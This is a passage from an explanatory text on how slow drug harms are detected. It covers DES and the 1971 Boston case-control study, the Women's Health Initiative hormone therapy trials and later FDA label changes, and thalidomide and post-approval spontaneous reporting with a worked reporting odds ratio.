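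### Why prescribing continued

Hoover, Hyer and colleagues reported in *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In Utero to Diethylstilbestrol* (2011) that prescribing fell after the trials, but it did not stop. Heinonen used market research data in *Diethylstilbestrol in Pregnancy* (1972) to estimate that 10,000 to 16,000 American girls were born each year between 1960 and 1970 to mothers who had taken DES. His upper limit was 50,000 a year.

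One reason doctors kept prescribing DES was the Smiths' standing. They replied to Dieckmann that their experience with DES "continues to be satisfactory", and many doctors trusted leading specialists over the trial's results. Companies also kept advertising the drug. And the trial seemed to show that DES was useless, not dangerous, so a doctor facing a frightened woman who had already lost a baby may well have felt that there was no harm in trying it. Nothing that doctors saw in the 1950s would have changed their minds, because the oldest DES daughters were still children.

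### Eight patients in Boston

Between 1966 and 1969, doctors in Boston treated a handful of girls and young women for adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer of gland-like tissue. Most had a type called clear-cell adenocarcinoma. Doctors had hardly ever seen this cancer in anyone so young. According to the epidemiologist Dick Clapp, one patient told her doctor that her mother had taken DES during pregnancy, and the doctors then asked the other patients about it.

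Arthur Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer followed this up with a case-control study, published in 1971. Such a study starts with people who have a disease and compares their past with that of similar people who don't. The researchers had eight patients, and matched each with four young women born at about the same time in the same hospital. They then interviewed all the mothers:

| | Mother took DES | Mother did not take DES |
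|---|---|---|
| Patients | 7 | 1 |
| Controls | 0 | 32 |

Seven of the 40 mothers took DES. If the drug had nothing to do with the cancer, every group of seven mothers would be equally likely to be the one that took it, and there are 18,643,560 such groups. Only eight of them consist entirely of patients' mothers, because there were eight patients and each group leaves out one of their mothers. The probability that all seven would be patients' mothers by chance is therefore 8/18,643,560, or about 1 in 2.3 million.

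This calculation ignores the matching. A calculation that includes it uses the seven groups of five in which one mother had used DES. By chance alone, she would be the patient's mother one time in five. She was the patient's mother in all seven groups, and the probability of that happening by chance is (1/5)⁷, or 1 in 78,125.

Another possible objection is that a patient had suggested DES to the researchers, so her case shouldn't count as a test of the idea. Leaving out one exposed patient and her four controls, and again ignoring the matching, gives a probability of 7/1,623,160, or about 1 in 232,000, so chance is still not a serious explanation.

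Confounding was a more reasonable worry. The patients' mothers were also more likely than the controls' mothers to have bled during pregnancy and to have miscarried before, which is presumably why doctors had given them DES. Whatever was wrong with those pregnancies might have caused the cancer. But bleeding and miscarriage had always been common, so they don't easily explain why this cancer had not been common in young women before.

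Eight patients were enough to reveal the harm because the cancer was so rare without DES. Hoover, Hyer and colleagues later followed more than 4,600 women whose mothers had taken the drug. Ordinary US rates predicted about 0.1 cases of clear-cell cancer of the vagina or cervix in this group. Four women developed it, which is 39 times the expected number (95% confidence interval 15 to 104). A disease this closely tied to one cause is sometimes called a signature disease. Doctors who see a few cases know that something unusual has happened and have a short list of possible causes to ask about.

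The FDA acted against the use of DES in pregnancy the same year. Herbst recalls in *History of Medicine* (2015) that he and the pathologist Robert Scully set up a registry to collect cases. By the following year, they had histories from the mothers of 66 patients (Herbst, 1972). Forty-nine mothers had taken DES or a related drug, nine had taken an unidentified drug for bleeding or earlier pregnancy losses, and eight had no history of such treatment. So the cancer can probably occur without DES, although some mothers may have forgotten what they took twenty years earlier. Later work estimated that about 1 in 1,000 DES daughters develop the cancer, with an average age at diagnosis of 19.

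These dates explain most of the three decades. Use in pregnancy became common only in the late 1940s, the cancer took about twenty years to appear, and doctors identified the cause within about five years of the first Boston cases. In the formula for harm already caused, *L* was about 20 years and *D* about 5. Five years is fast for a handful of doctors without a monitoring system, and even perfect detection could have shortened the delay by only those five years.

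### The harm that nobody had noticed

The cancer turned out to be a very small part of the damage. Hoover, Hyer and colleagues combined three groups of women whom researchers had begun following in the 1970s, 4,653 of them exposed to DES in the womb and 1,927 not. Medical records or trial documents showed who belonged in which group, so the study did not depend on mothers' memories. The researchers estimated how many women had each problem by age 45, or by 55 for cancers and precancerous changes of the cervix:

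| Outcome | DES daughters | Unexposed women | Extra women affected per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature birth | 53.3% | 17.8% | 354 |
| Infertility | 33.3% | 15.5% | 178 |
| Pregnancy loss at 14 to 27 weeks | 16.4% | 1.7% | 147 |
| Ectopic pregnancy (outside the womb) | 14.6% | 2.9% | 117 |
| Death of a newborn | 7.8% | 0.6% | 72 |
| Menopause before 45 | 5.1% | 1.7% | 34 |
| Breast cancer at 40 or over | 3.9% | 2.2% | 17 |
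| Clear-cell cancer | 0.1% | No cases | About 1 |

The figures for pregnancy problems cover only women who had been pregnant, and the figures for births cover only women who had given birth. For every DES daughter with clear-cell cancer, well over a hundred were infertile because of the drug. DES, which doctors prescribed to prevent pregnancy loss, also caused pregnancy loss among these daughters.

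These estimates may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose outcomes that earlier analyses of the same women had linked to DES. The women also reported most of the reproductive problems themselves, and those who knew about their exposure may have been more likely to report them. But the results were similar for problems that happened before the women learned of their exposure. Risks were also mostly higher in women with abnormal vaginal tissue, a sign of early exposure and a high dose.

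The best evidence against confounding comes from the Chicago trial, in which the treatment a woman received did not depend on how her pregnancy was going. Daughters of the women who took DES were about twice as likely as the placebo group's daughters to have one of the 12 problems studied (a hazard ratio of 2.17 in Hoover's slides, compared with 2.08 for all the groups combined). The trial had too few daughters to test the cancer link, but it makes it very hard to blame the reproductive harm on the mothers' pregnancy troubles.

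Doctors were unlikely to notice this larger harm on their own. About one in six unexposed women was infertile by the same definition, so a gynaecologist would have had no reason to ask an infertile patient what her mother had taken in 1950. Researchers examined thousands of DES daughters because a rare cancer had already led them to suspect the drug.

The cancer may take longer to appear than the first cases suggested. *Cancer of the vagina* (2021), a medical review, cites a study of 420 cases in which most patients were young but there was a small second peak at age 42. White, Weir and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*, found higher rates in women born between 1947 and 1971 than in women born earlier. That comparison is crude, since most women born in the DES years had no exposure, but it is a reason to keep monitoring for the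 cancer.

### Mothers, sons and grandchildren

The women who took DES seem to have a modestly higher risk of breast cancer. *Government apologises to DES drug victims after ITV News investigation* (Corker and Kilraine, 2025) puts the increase at about 30%. There are fewer studies of their sons, but these suggest more genital abnormalities and possibly more infertility.

The evidence on mental illness is contradictory. In the follow-up of a British randomised trial, *A randomized double-blind controlled trial of the value of stilboestrol therapy* (1983), family doctors reported psychiatric illness, especially depression and anxiety, about twice as often in the treated mothers' children as in the control group's. Hoover, Hyer and colleagues found similar rates of depression and anxiety in American DES daughters and unexposed women. The British finding deserves some weight because it comes from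 a randomised trial, but no second trial has shown the same thing, so the question remains open.

DES certainly harmed some grandchildren of the women who took it. The drug had damaged their daughters' reproductive organs, and some of the daughters gave birth prematurely to babies who died. It is much less clear whether DES also causes changes that pass to healthy-looking grandchildren and make them ill later. Animal studies suggest that it can, and some human studies report irregular periods in granddaughters and malformations in grandsons. Most of these grandchildren are still too young for anyone to know their risk of cancers that usually appear later in life.

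### If DES had caused a common cancer

Hoover's slides say that one lesson of DES is that alert clinicians and alert mothers "notice the unusual". They can detect a harm this way only if it is unusual. Among the unexposed women in the follow-up, about 22 in 1,000 developed breast cancer between the ages of 40 and 55. If DES had caused no clear-cell cancer but one extra case of breast cancer per 1,000 daughters, the figure for exposed women would have been 23, a hazard ratio of about 1.05.

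A case-control study of breast cancer would have been almost useless. Mothers had taken DES in 1.5% of pregnancies at Boston Lying-in Hospital, the highest rate among the hospitals Heinonen examined. At that rate, researchers interviewing the mothers of 1,000 breast cancer patients would expect about 16 to have taken DES, compared with 15 among the mothers of 1,000 healthy women.

Following the daughters would have been hardly more practical. The formula used earlier for the invented pill gives the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

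4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln 23/22)² ≈ 16,000 cases

At these rates, researchers would have had to follow about 700,000 women to age 55, half of them DES daughters. Brackbill and Berendes cite an estimate that as many as 2 million American women took DES in pregnancy, which would mean about a million daughters, so researchers would have had to find about a third of them. The cases would also have appeared mostly in the 1990s and 2000s rather than the late 1960s. Very likely, nobody would have found the link, and doctors would have stopped prescribing DES only when they lost interest in it.

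The real evidence on breast cancer supports this. Hoover, Hyer and colleagues found a hazard ratio of 1.82 at age 40 and over, a far larger effect than the hypothetical one, but the confidence interval ran from 1.04 to 3.18, and the interval for the number of extra cases included zero. A Dutch study found no significant increase. Forty years after the Boston study, when DES was already notorious and researchers were following thousands of daughters, they still could not be sure whether it caused breast cancer, one of the most common cancers in women.

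### The trial, the children and the records

Ignoring the Chicago trial was the most harmful failure and the easiest to avoid. By the more likely of Heinonen's estimates, between 100,000 and 160,000 American girls were exposed in the 1960s alone, well after four trials had found no benefit. If their risks matched those in the later follow-up, DES caused 100 to 160 cases of clear-cell cancer among them and made roughly 18,000 to 28,000 infertile. Regulators could have prevented this without a long-term safety study by requiring evidence that a drug for healthy pregnant women did some good.

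Nobody planned to follow the children, either. The Chicago trial exposed 414 daughters to DES before birth, but researchers did not begin examining them until 1975. Following them from birth would probably not have revealed the cancer, because at a risk of 1 in 1,000 there was only about a one-in-three chance that any of them would develop it. It would have revealed the reproductive harm, but only once the daughters tried to have children, in about the 1970s. Follow-up would therefore have led to the discovery only slightly sooner, but the discovery would no longer have depended on a distinctive disease and a patient who happened to mention her mother's pills.

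The British health minister Gerard Vaughan (1981) told Parliament that new guidelines on animal studies of cancer and reproduction would help identify delayed harms like those of DES. But the standard versions of both kinds of study, described earlier, can still miss a drug that acts in the womb and causes tumours in middle age.

Poor records have prolonged the harm. Estimates of how many Americans were exposed run as high as ten million, the figure in *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) in the US*, a university history, and nobody can check them. In Britain, doctors prescribed DES to perhaps 300,000 women. The medicines regulator claimed for more than a decade that the authorities had advised doctors in 1973 to stop giving it to women before menopause. It admitted in September 2025 that this was wrong, Corker and Kilraine reported in *Government admits state failed women given toxic pregnancy drug*.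 In the 1973 letter, the authorities had only told doctors about the American study and said that Britain had no known cases, according to NHS England's *NHS Letter on DES exposure* (2025). Some women received DES in pregnancy until the 1980s.

The British government apologised in November 2025, without accepting liability. The next month NHS England asked cancer specialists to make doctors aware of the existing guidance on extra examinations for women who know or believe they were exposed. But the health minister Zubir Ahmed (2025), in *Diethylstilbestrol*, had said there were no plans for a public information campaign. In February 2026 campaigners were still pressing for a public inquiry and a screening programme, according to The Independent's *Victims to call for inquiry into ‘scandal’ of cancer-linked pregnancy drug*.

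The Chicago doctors had put all their data on punched cards, and more than twenty years later researchers contacted and enrolled 83% of the daughters exposed in the trial. In Britain, Corker and Kilraine found documents suggesting that up to 600 women in a 1950s DES trial may never have known they were taking part. Their children, now around seventy, are entitled to the extra examinations, but any whose mothers didn't know have no reason to ask for them.

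## What did trials of hormone therapy find in healthy women?

Menopausal hormone therapy, unlike DES, works for the purpose most women take it for, which is to relieve hot flushes and night sweats. It does this within weeks by replacing some of the oestrogen that the ovaries stop making at around 50. By the 1990s doctors were also recommending it to women who felt well, mainly to protect their hearts. In 2002 a large randomised trial found that the most popular combination of hormones did not protect the heart and slightly raised the risk of breast cancer. Use then fell sharply, even among women who had good reason to take hormones, and US regulators are now removing many of the warnings they issued after the trial.

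### Why healthy women took hormones

Doctors began prescribing Premarin, a mixture of oestrogens from the urine of pregnant mares, for menopausal symptoms in the 1940s. In the 1970s researchers found that oestrogen multiplied the risk of endometrial cancer, which starts in the lining of the womb. Doctors responded by adding a progestin, a synthetic relative of the hormone progesterone, which counters this effect. After a hysterectomy (removal of the womb), women could still take oestrogen alone.

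Doctors then came to prescribe hormones more for prevention than for symptoms. Medical societies encouraged women of all ages to take them to prevent heart attacks, according to the Women's Health Initiative's comments to the FDA (2025), written by the researchers who ran the main trials. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, a catalogue of medical practices that later trials overturned, ranks hormones as the most commonly prescribed drugs of the 1990s. Estimates of the share of American women past menopause who took hormones around 2000 range from 27% to more than 40%.

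The evidence that hormone therapy protected the heart looked strong. Many observational studies had found that women on hormones had 40% to 50% less heart disease than other women. Oestrogen also improved cholesterol, a well-established surrogate endpoint, and experiments in monkeys suggested protection too. But nobody had yet run a large randomised trial in healthy women.

### How healthier users make a drug look good

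Women who chose hormones tended to be younger and healthier than those who didn't, and to have better habits. Researchers call this kind of confounding healthy-user bias, and an invented example shows how large it can be. Suppose that careful women have 20 heart attacks per 10,000 a year and less careful women have 60. Of the women on hormones, 80% are careful, compared with 30% of the rest. If hormones have no effect at all on the heart, the yearly rates per 10,000 are:

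users: 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28

non-users: 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 60 = 48

The users have 42% fewer heart attacks, even though the hormones have no effect. If hormones raised every woman's risk by 20%, the users' rate would be 33.6, and hormones would still appear to prevent 30% of heart attacks.

Researchers can correct for this if they know who is careful, because they can then compare careful users with careful non-users. They can record smoking and weight, but medical files leave out much of what makes a person careful.

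Healthy-user bias is probably only part of the explanation, since hormones also seemed to protect women who already had heart disease. The Women's Health Initiative investigators attributed much of the rest to how long the women in these studies had been on treatment. Hormones raise the risk of a heart attack in the first two years, and the women who get through that period are less susceptible than average. A study of mostly long-term users will therefore make the drug look safer than it is for someone starting it. When researchers reanalysed observational data by following women from their first pill, as a trial would, they also found the early harm.

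The first warning came in 1998 from HERS, a randomised trial of oestrogen plus a progestin in 2,763 women with heart disease. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* (Buzduga, Bobu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the treated women had about 50% more coronary events than the placebo group in the first year, but that the groups did not differ over the whole trial. At the time, many researchers thought the early harm might be confined to women whose hearts were already damaged.

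### The Women's Health Initiative trials

The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), funded mainly by the US National Institutes of Health, was designed primarily to test whether hormones prevented heart disease in women who were mostly healthy. Between 1993 and 1998, it enrolled 27,347 women at 40 US centres. They were aged 50 to 79, with an average age of about 63. In one trial, 16,608 women with a womb took either a placebo or a daily pill containing Premarin's oestrogens and a progestin called medroxyprogesterone acetate. In the other, 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy took either the oestrogens alone or a placebo. The researchers named breast cancer in advance as the main harm to watch for.

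An independent safety board compared the groups every six months. By late 1999 it had seen slightly more heart attacks, strokes and blood clots among women on the combined pill. Participants were told of this increase in 2000 and 2001, at the board's direction. The trial continued because it was still unclear whether the overall benefits outweighed the risks.

On 31 May 2002 the board found that the test statistic for breast cancer had crossed the limit for stopping the trial. The limit was stricter than the usual threshold for significance because checking the data ten times gives ten chances of a false alarm. The test also gave more weight to late cases than to early ones, since the designers expected any effect on cancer to take years. The WHI Writing Group (2002) reported a z-score of −3.19, past the limit of −2.32, in *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal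 Women*. The women stopped taking the combined pill in July, about three years earlier than planned. The oestrogen-alone trial continued until February 2004, when the National Institutes of Health ended it because of extra strokes.

Manson, Chlebowski and colleagues (2013), in *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Health Outcomes During the Intervention and Extended Poststopping Phases*, gave the complete results for the treatment period, a median of 5.6 years on the combined pill and 7.2 years on oestrogen alone. The differences below are cases per 10,000 person-years, compared with placebo:

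| Outcome | Combined pill: hazard ratio (95% interval) | Difference | Oestrogen alone: hazard ratio (95% interval) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.18 (0.95–1.45) | +6 | 0.94 (0.78–1.14) | −3 |
| Stroke | 1.37 (1.07–1.76) | +9 | 1.35 (1.07–1.70) | +11 |
| Blood clot in the lungs | 1.98 (1.36–2.87) | +9 | 1.35 (0.89–2.05) | +4 |
| Blood clot in a deep vein | 1.87 (1.37–2.54) | +12 | 1.48 (1.06–2.07) | +7 |
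| Invasive breast cancer | 1.24 (1.01–1.53) | +9 | 0.79 (0.61–1.02) | −7 |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.62 (0.43–0.89) | −6 | 1.15 (0.81–1.64) | +2 |
| Hip fracture | 0.67 (0.47–0.95) | −6 | 0.67 (0.46–0.96) | −6 |
| Any fracture | 0.76 (0.69–0.83) | −51 | 0.72 (0.64–0.80) | −61 |
| Dementia, age 65 and over | 2.01 (1.19–3.42) | +23 | 1.47 (0.85–2.52) | +15 |
| Death from any cause | 0.97 (0.81–1.16) | −1 | 1.03 (0.88–1.21) | +3 |

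Neither treatment prevented heart disease. The combined pill improved women's cholesterol about as expected. After a year, their LDL, the harmful kind, had fallen by 12.7% compared with placebo, but they had more heart attacks than women taking placebo. LDL cholesterol is one of the best-tested surrogate endpoints in medicine, so this result is a reason to be wary of any preventive pill whose main evidence is a newer marker, such as an ageing clock.

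The individual risks were small. The researchers also counted how many women had at least one of the most serious outcomes, including heart disease, stroke, clots in the lungs, cancer, hip fracture and death. Among women assigned to the combined pill, 20 more per 10,000 had such an outcome each year, or about one more in every 100 over five years. These figures probably understate the effect of taking the pill consistently, because 42% of the women assigned to it stopped at some point. When the Writing Group excluded follow-up after women stopped taking the pill, the hazard ratio for breast cancer rose from 1.26 to 1.49.

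### Which harms came early and which came late

The Writing Group's first report includes results for each year. These are the rates on the combined pill divided by the rates on placebo:

| Year | Blood clots | Heart disease | Stroke | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 1.78 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 2.26 | 1.15 | 1.72 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.06 | 1.79 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.84 | 0.99 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
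| 5 | 2.49 | 2.38 | 1.87 | 2.64 |
| 6 and later | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 1.12 |

Single entries are unreliable because some rest on few cases. The jump in heart disease in year five, for example, comes from 23 cases against 9. But the general pattern is clear enough, with clots and heart attacks increasing almost at once, strokes in the second year, and breast cancer only from about the fourth.

After three years, 65 women on the combined pill had developed breast cancer, compared with 70 on placebo. If the trial had ended then, it would have reported no sign of a breast cancer risk and perhaps a hint of protection, even though its 16,608 women made it far larger than regulators normally require. From the fourth year on, 101 women on the pill developed breast cancer, compared with 54 on placebo. Some of the early shortfall may have been delayed diagnosis, since the combined pill makes breast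 tissue denser and tumours harder to see on a mammogram. The tumours that doctors did find in women on the pill were larger and more advanced than those in the placebo group.

A difference in breast cancer deaths took even longer to appear. When the trial stopped, three women on the combined pill and two on placebo had died of breast cancer. The difference became statistically significant only after an average of 11 years, with 96% more breast cancer deaths in the hormone group. That result was based on few deaths, and in the trial's 20-year update the excess was smaller and no longer significant. The evidence for an increase in diagnoses is much stronger. After 13 years, 434 women assigned to the combined pill had developed breast cancer, against 323 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.48). The extra risk of clots, strokes and heart attacks largely disappeared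 once women stopped treatment, but the extra risk of breast cancer persisted.

Oestrogen alone had the opposite effect on breast cancer. Over 13 years, 168 women on it developed the disease, compared with 216 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 0.79 (0.65 to 0.97). This benefit also became significant only years after the women had stopped. Breast cancer rates in the two placebo groups were similar, so the most likely cause of the difference between the trials is the progestin, which doctors had added to prevent another slow harm, endometrial cancer.

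Oestrogen alone may also cause a slow-emerging harm, ovarian cancer. Too few women developed it during treatment for Manson and colleagues to report a result. By 2024, after much longer follow-up, WHI researchers had found about twice as many cases in women assigned to oestrogen alone as in those assigned to placebo. They are still studying rare outcomes more than 20 years after treatment ended, most recently in *Menopausal hormone therapy and primary liver cancer* (2026).

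### Why eight patients were not enough this time

The 1971 study of DES needed only eight patients, because the cancer DES caused was almost unknown in young women. Breast cancer is common, so no doctor could notice the increase caused by the combined pill. Among 500 patients, a doctor would expect about eleven cases in five years if all of them took the pill, and nine if none did.

A very large observational study would not have settled the question either, because adding more women makes a result more precise but does not remove bias. In the invented example above, the differences between careful and careless women made a 20% increase in risk look like a 30% reduction, and they would do the same in a study of ten million women. Bias that large could easily hide a hazard ratio of 1.24, though it could not plausibly account for an increase as large as the one in clear-cell cancer among DES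 daughters.

Only random assignment solves this problem, and the trial has to be very large. By the formula used earlier, detecting a hazard ratio of 1.24 with 80% probability takes about 680 cases. The combined-pill trial recorded 361 during treatment, which gives roughly an even chance of detecting it with the ordinary test. The WHI investigators say the harm emerged about ten years before they expected to have enough data to detect it. The result would have been much easier to dismiss if they had not singled out breast cancer in advance, given more weight to late cases and followed the women after treatment.

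The trial was also possible only because hormones were already so popular. No company had to run it before selling the drug for prevention, and women had been taking the combination for more than 20 years by the time the result came.

### The retreat after 2002

The trials tested whether hormones prevent disease, and most participants had no hot flushes or only mild ones. When the results came out, the WHI's acting director, Jacques Rossouw, said short-term use for symptoms might still be reasonable, since the benefits were "likely to outweigh the risks". But women and their doctors mostly took the results to mean that hormones were dangerous.

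In US survey data that the WHI investigators cite, the share of women past menopause using hormones fell from 29.5% in 2001–2002 to 4.7% in 2017–2020. The fall was large at every age:

| Age | 2001–2002 | 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 52 | 26.2% | 9.4% |
| 52 to 64 | 38.5% | 4.5% |
| 65 and over | 23.2% | 4.3% |

Giving up hormones was the right response to the evidence for the oldest women, who were mostly taking them for prevention. US breast cancer rates dropped sharply in 2003, and a 2007 analysis attributed most of the drop to women stopping hormones. Such a quick change suggests that the combined pill had been speeding the growth of existing tumours.

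The trial data favored treatment for younger women with symptoms. Among women aged 50 to 54 who had hot flushes or night sweats at the start, 16% of those on the combined pill still had them a year later, compared with 45% on placebo, so about 2,800 more women per 10,000 were free of symptoms. Among all women in their fifties, about 12 more per 10,000 had a serious outcome each year on the combined pill than on placebo, a difference that chance could explain. A woman whose symptoms disrupt her sleep and work might well accept that risk, but a woman of the same age without symptoms would be taking it for very little benefit.

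In 2003 the FDA obscured this distinction by requiring a boxed warning, the most prominent safety warning on a US drug label, on all menopausal hormone products. These included patches and vaginal oestrogen, which the WHI had not tested, and vaginal products generally carry much lower risks. The warning followed so soon after the trial's publicity that nobody can say how much of the decline each caused. Medical schools also cut back on teaching doctors how to manage menopause.

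Researchers disagree about how much harm the fall in hormone therapy use did. One group estimated that, over ten years, avoiding oestrogen killed about 50,000 American women in their fifties who had had hysterectomies. They multiplied the reduction in deaths among women of that age in the oestrogen-alone trial by the fall in use. But the confidence interval for that reduction included no effect (hazard ratio 0.70, 0.46 to 1.09), so the true number of deaths could be zero. It is much more certain that women had hot flushes and lost sleep unnecessarily.

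### Does starting younger change the result?

Critics of the warning rely heavily on the timing hypothesis, which holds that oestrogen helps keep arteries healthy in women who start it soon after menopause, but does harm in older women whose arteries are already diseased. Women in the WHI were 63 on average, so the trial could have missed the benefit.

The oestrogen-alone trial gives this idea some support. Roehm (2015), in *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial*, calculated that for every 76 women who started oestrogen in their fifties, one fewer had a heart attack over the next 13 years. The hazard ratio for a heart attack was 0.60 (0.39 to 0.91) for these women, compared with 1.25 for women who started in their seventies, and the trend with age was unlikely to be due to chance. Roehm acknowledged that a result in one age group is not enough to justify guidelines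 on prevention.

The combined pill showed no such trend. Women who started it in their fifties had a hazard ratio for heart disease of 1.34 (0.82 to 2.19), no better than the older women's, and their relative increase in breast cancer was also about the same. The background rate of heart attacks and strokes rises with age, so the same hazard ratio means a much smaller absolute risk at 52 than at 75.

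Trials designed around timing have been small or have used surrogate endpoints. Buzduga and colleagues describe several:

- ELITE found that oestrogen slowed the thickening of an artery wall in women who had recently passed menopause, but not in those who had passed it long before. Heart scans showed no difference.
- KEEPS enrolled only women who had recently passed menopause, and it too measured arteries and not heart attacks. Roehm reports that it found no significant difference between hormones and placebo.
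- DOPS, a Danish trial in women who had just been through menopause, did count serious events. After ten years, the hormone group had about half as many deaths, heart attacks and cases of heart failure (hazard ratio 0.48, 0.26 to 0.87). But the trial was small, and the women knew whether they were taking hormones.

A recent Swedish study analysed the records of 919,614 women aged 50 to 58 as though they had been in a trial. It found slightly more heart disease in those who took combined pills (hazard ratio 1.21, 1.00 to 1.46), which counts against the idea that starting early makes these pills good for the heart. Patches looked safer, although doctors may have had reasons for giving some women patches and others pills.

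The WHI investigators accept that women who start hormone therapy young have lower absolute risks. But they say the claim that starting at 50 and continuing for decades will protect the heart in old age "reflects hope rather than solid scientific evidence". Testing that claim would take a huge trial in which women kept taking their assigned pills for decades, and the investigators do not think anyone could run one. They are right that the evidence so far leaves the question open.

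### The FDA changes its mind

In July 2025 the FDA held an expert panel on hormone therapy, and on 10 November it began removing most of the boxed warnings. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, said the warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia would go, but the endometrial cancer warning would stay on oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body. The FDA approved the first six new labels in February 2026 and three more, all for patches, on 30 October. *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026), from EconoTimes, notes that warnings about heart disease and breast cancer remain further down the labels.

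HHS made a reasonable case that the old warning was misleading for many women. The trial's participants were on average over ten years older than a typical woman going through menopause, and today's users more often take other hormones or use patches. The new labels recommend starting before 60 or within ten years of menopause.

HHS's account of the breast cancer evidence is much weaker. It described the increase in the WHI as "statistically non-significant". The confidence interval in the 2002 paper just touched 1.00, but the test chosen in advance for stopping the trial was clearly significant, and so were the complete results and the long-term follow-up. The increase also held for women who had started the combined pill before 60, whose hazard ratio for breast cancer after 20 years was 1.36 (1.09 to 1.69). The formulation is still in use, and in the same announcement HHS welcomed a new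 generic version of Premarin, the oestrogen used in both trials.

HHS also said that women who start early may cut their risk of heart and circulatory disease by as much as 50% and of Alzheimer's disease by 35%. Its deputy secretary, Jim O'Neill, presented hormones as a way for women to extend "their vigor". No large trial supports these claims. About seven years after the trial, a WHI study found no lasting cognitive benefit in women who had taken hormones in their early fifties.

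There is stronger evidence for the claim that women who start hormones early are less likely to die. Across both WHI trials, 70 women in their fifties died while assigned to hormones and 98 while assigned to placebo. Combining the two results gives a hazard ratio of about 0.69, with an interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.93. However, this is one of three age groups. The researchers planned from the start to compare age groups, but they did not design the trials to study younger women separately, and the trend in deaths with age was significant only in the trial of oestrogen alone. Across all ages, *Menopausal hormone therapy and long-term all-cause and cause-specific mortality* (Manson, Aragaki and Rossouw, 2017) found no effect on deaths over 18 years.

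The trial's researchers disagree about the new labels. The WHI takes no position on the boxed warning, and it had asked the FDA to reconsider applying results from pills to vaginal products. Nanette Santoro, a lead WHI researcher, told Scientific American in *FDA Strips Health Risk Warnings from Menopause Hormone Therapy* that the change was good overall, but that hormones are not "the elixir of youth". But Rossouw, in a commentary included in *WHI responds to FDA removal of black box warning on hormonal therapies*, accused the agency of failing to give women and doctors reliable information.

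Former members of the trials' safety board also objected to the process. In a February 2026 article in the medical journal JAMA, they called for an open advisory committee and warned that women might not learn of well-established risks. The FDA did not convene such a committee in November 2025 or for the October labels. At a briefing on the October labels, officials said they could supply the supporting evidence later.

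The critics have a good point about process, and it matters because the FDA risks repeating its mistake of treating different hormone products alike. In 2003 it put a warning based largely on one combined pill on every hormone product, and it is now removing the same warnings from products with very different evidence behind them. Removing the breast cancer warning from the box makes sense for vaginal oestrogen, and probably for oestrogen alone, which reduced breast cancer in the trial. It is hard to justify for the combined pill, whose main slow harm is breast cancer. The extra cases tend to start in the fourth year of use, and a woman who feels well after three years has no way of knowing this.

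Patches fall between these cases. Demand for them rose after the February labels, and manufacturers now make twice as many as a year ago. Patches seem to cause fewer clots than pills, but no trial on the scale of the WHI has tested whether a patch combined with a progestin or progesterone raises the risk of breast cancer. An increase as small as the one the WHI reported in 2002 would be just as hard for doctors to notice.

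## How well does safety monitoring after approval detect slow harms?

If patches slightly raise the risk of breast cancer, regulators would have to detect the increase with the systems they use to monitor drugs already on sale. These systems are fairly good at detecting harms that are unusual or that follow soon after treatment. They are much worse at detecting common diseases that appear years later, partly because governments built the first of these systems in response to a very different kind of harm.

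### Thalidomide and the reporting systems

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The drug caused severe malformations in about 10,000 children, most often missing or shortened arms and legs. In late 1961 two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney, independently linked the malformations to thalidomide, and Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany that November.

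Thalidomide's harm appeared sooner than that of DES. The drug damaged the embryo in the first weeks of pregnancy, and the malformations were visible at birth about eight months later. Most obstetricians had never seen such malformations before. Identifying the cause still took four years, partly because each doctor saw only a few cases and had nowhere to report them.

Governments responded with spontaneous reporting systems, which let doctors, and later patients, report suspected harms from a drug. Britain started its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, and the World Health Organization (WHO) began pooling reports from different countries in 1968. Its database, VigiBase, held more than nine million reports by 2010, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018). A system like this might well have detected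 thalidomide's harms a year or two earlier.

### From a report to a safety signal

A doctor who suspects that a drug has injured a patient fills in a form with the drug, the injury and the dates. Companies must also pass on reports they receive. Staff give each injury a term from a standard medical dictionary and try to remove duplicate reports. A computer then searches for drugs that are reported with a particular injury more often than expected.

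One common measure for this is the reporting odds ratio. Suppose a database contains 1,000 reports about a new drug and 500,000 about all other drugs:

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 980 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 498,000 |

For the new drug, the odds that a report concerns liver failure are 20 to 980. For the other drugs, they are 2,000 to 498,000. The ratio of the two is

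(20 ÷ 980) ÷ (2,000 ÷ 498,000) ≈ 5.1

To allow for chance, analysts calculate a confidence interval. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is the square root of the sum of one over each number in the table:

√(1/20 + 1/980 + 1/2,000 + 1/498,000) ≈ 0.227

Multiplying this by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 7.9. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the smallest number, the 20 reports. A common rule is to investigate further if there are at least three reports and the lower end of the interval is above 1, so this drug would meet it.

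Assessors then read the individual reports. They check whether the injury began after the patient took the drug, whether the patient recovered after stopping it, whether the injury returned when the patient took it again, and whether another illness or medicine could explain the injury. If they still suspect the drug, they have a safety signal, and the regulator may change the label or ask for a proper study.

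### Why reports miss slow harms

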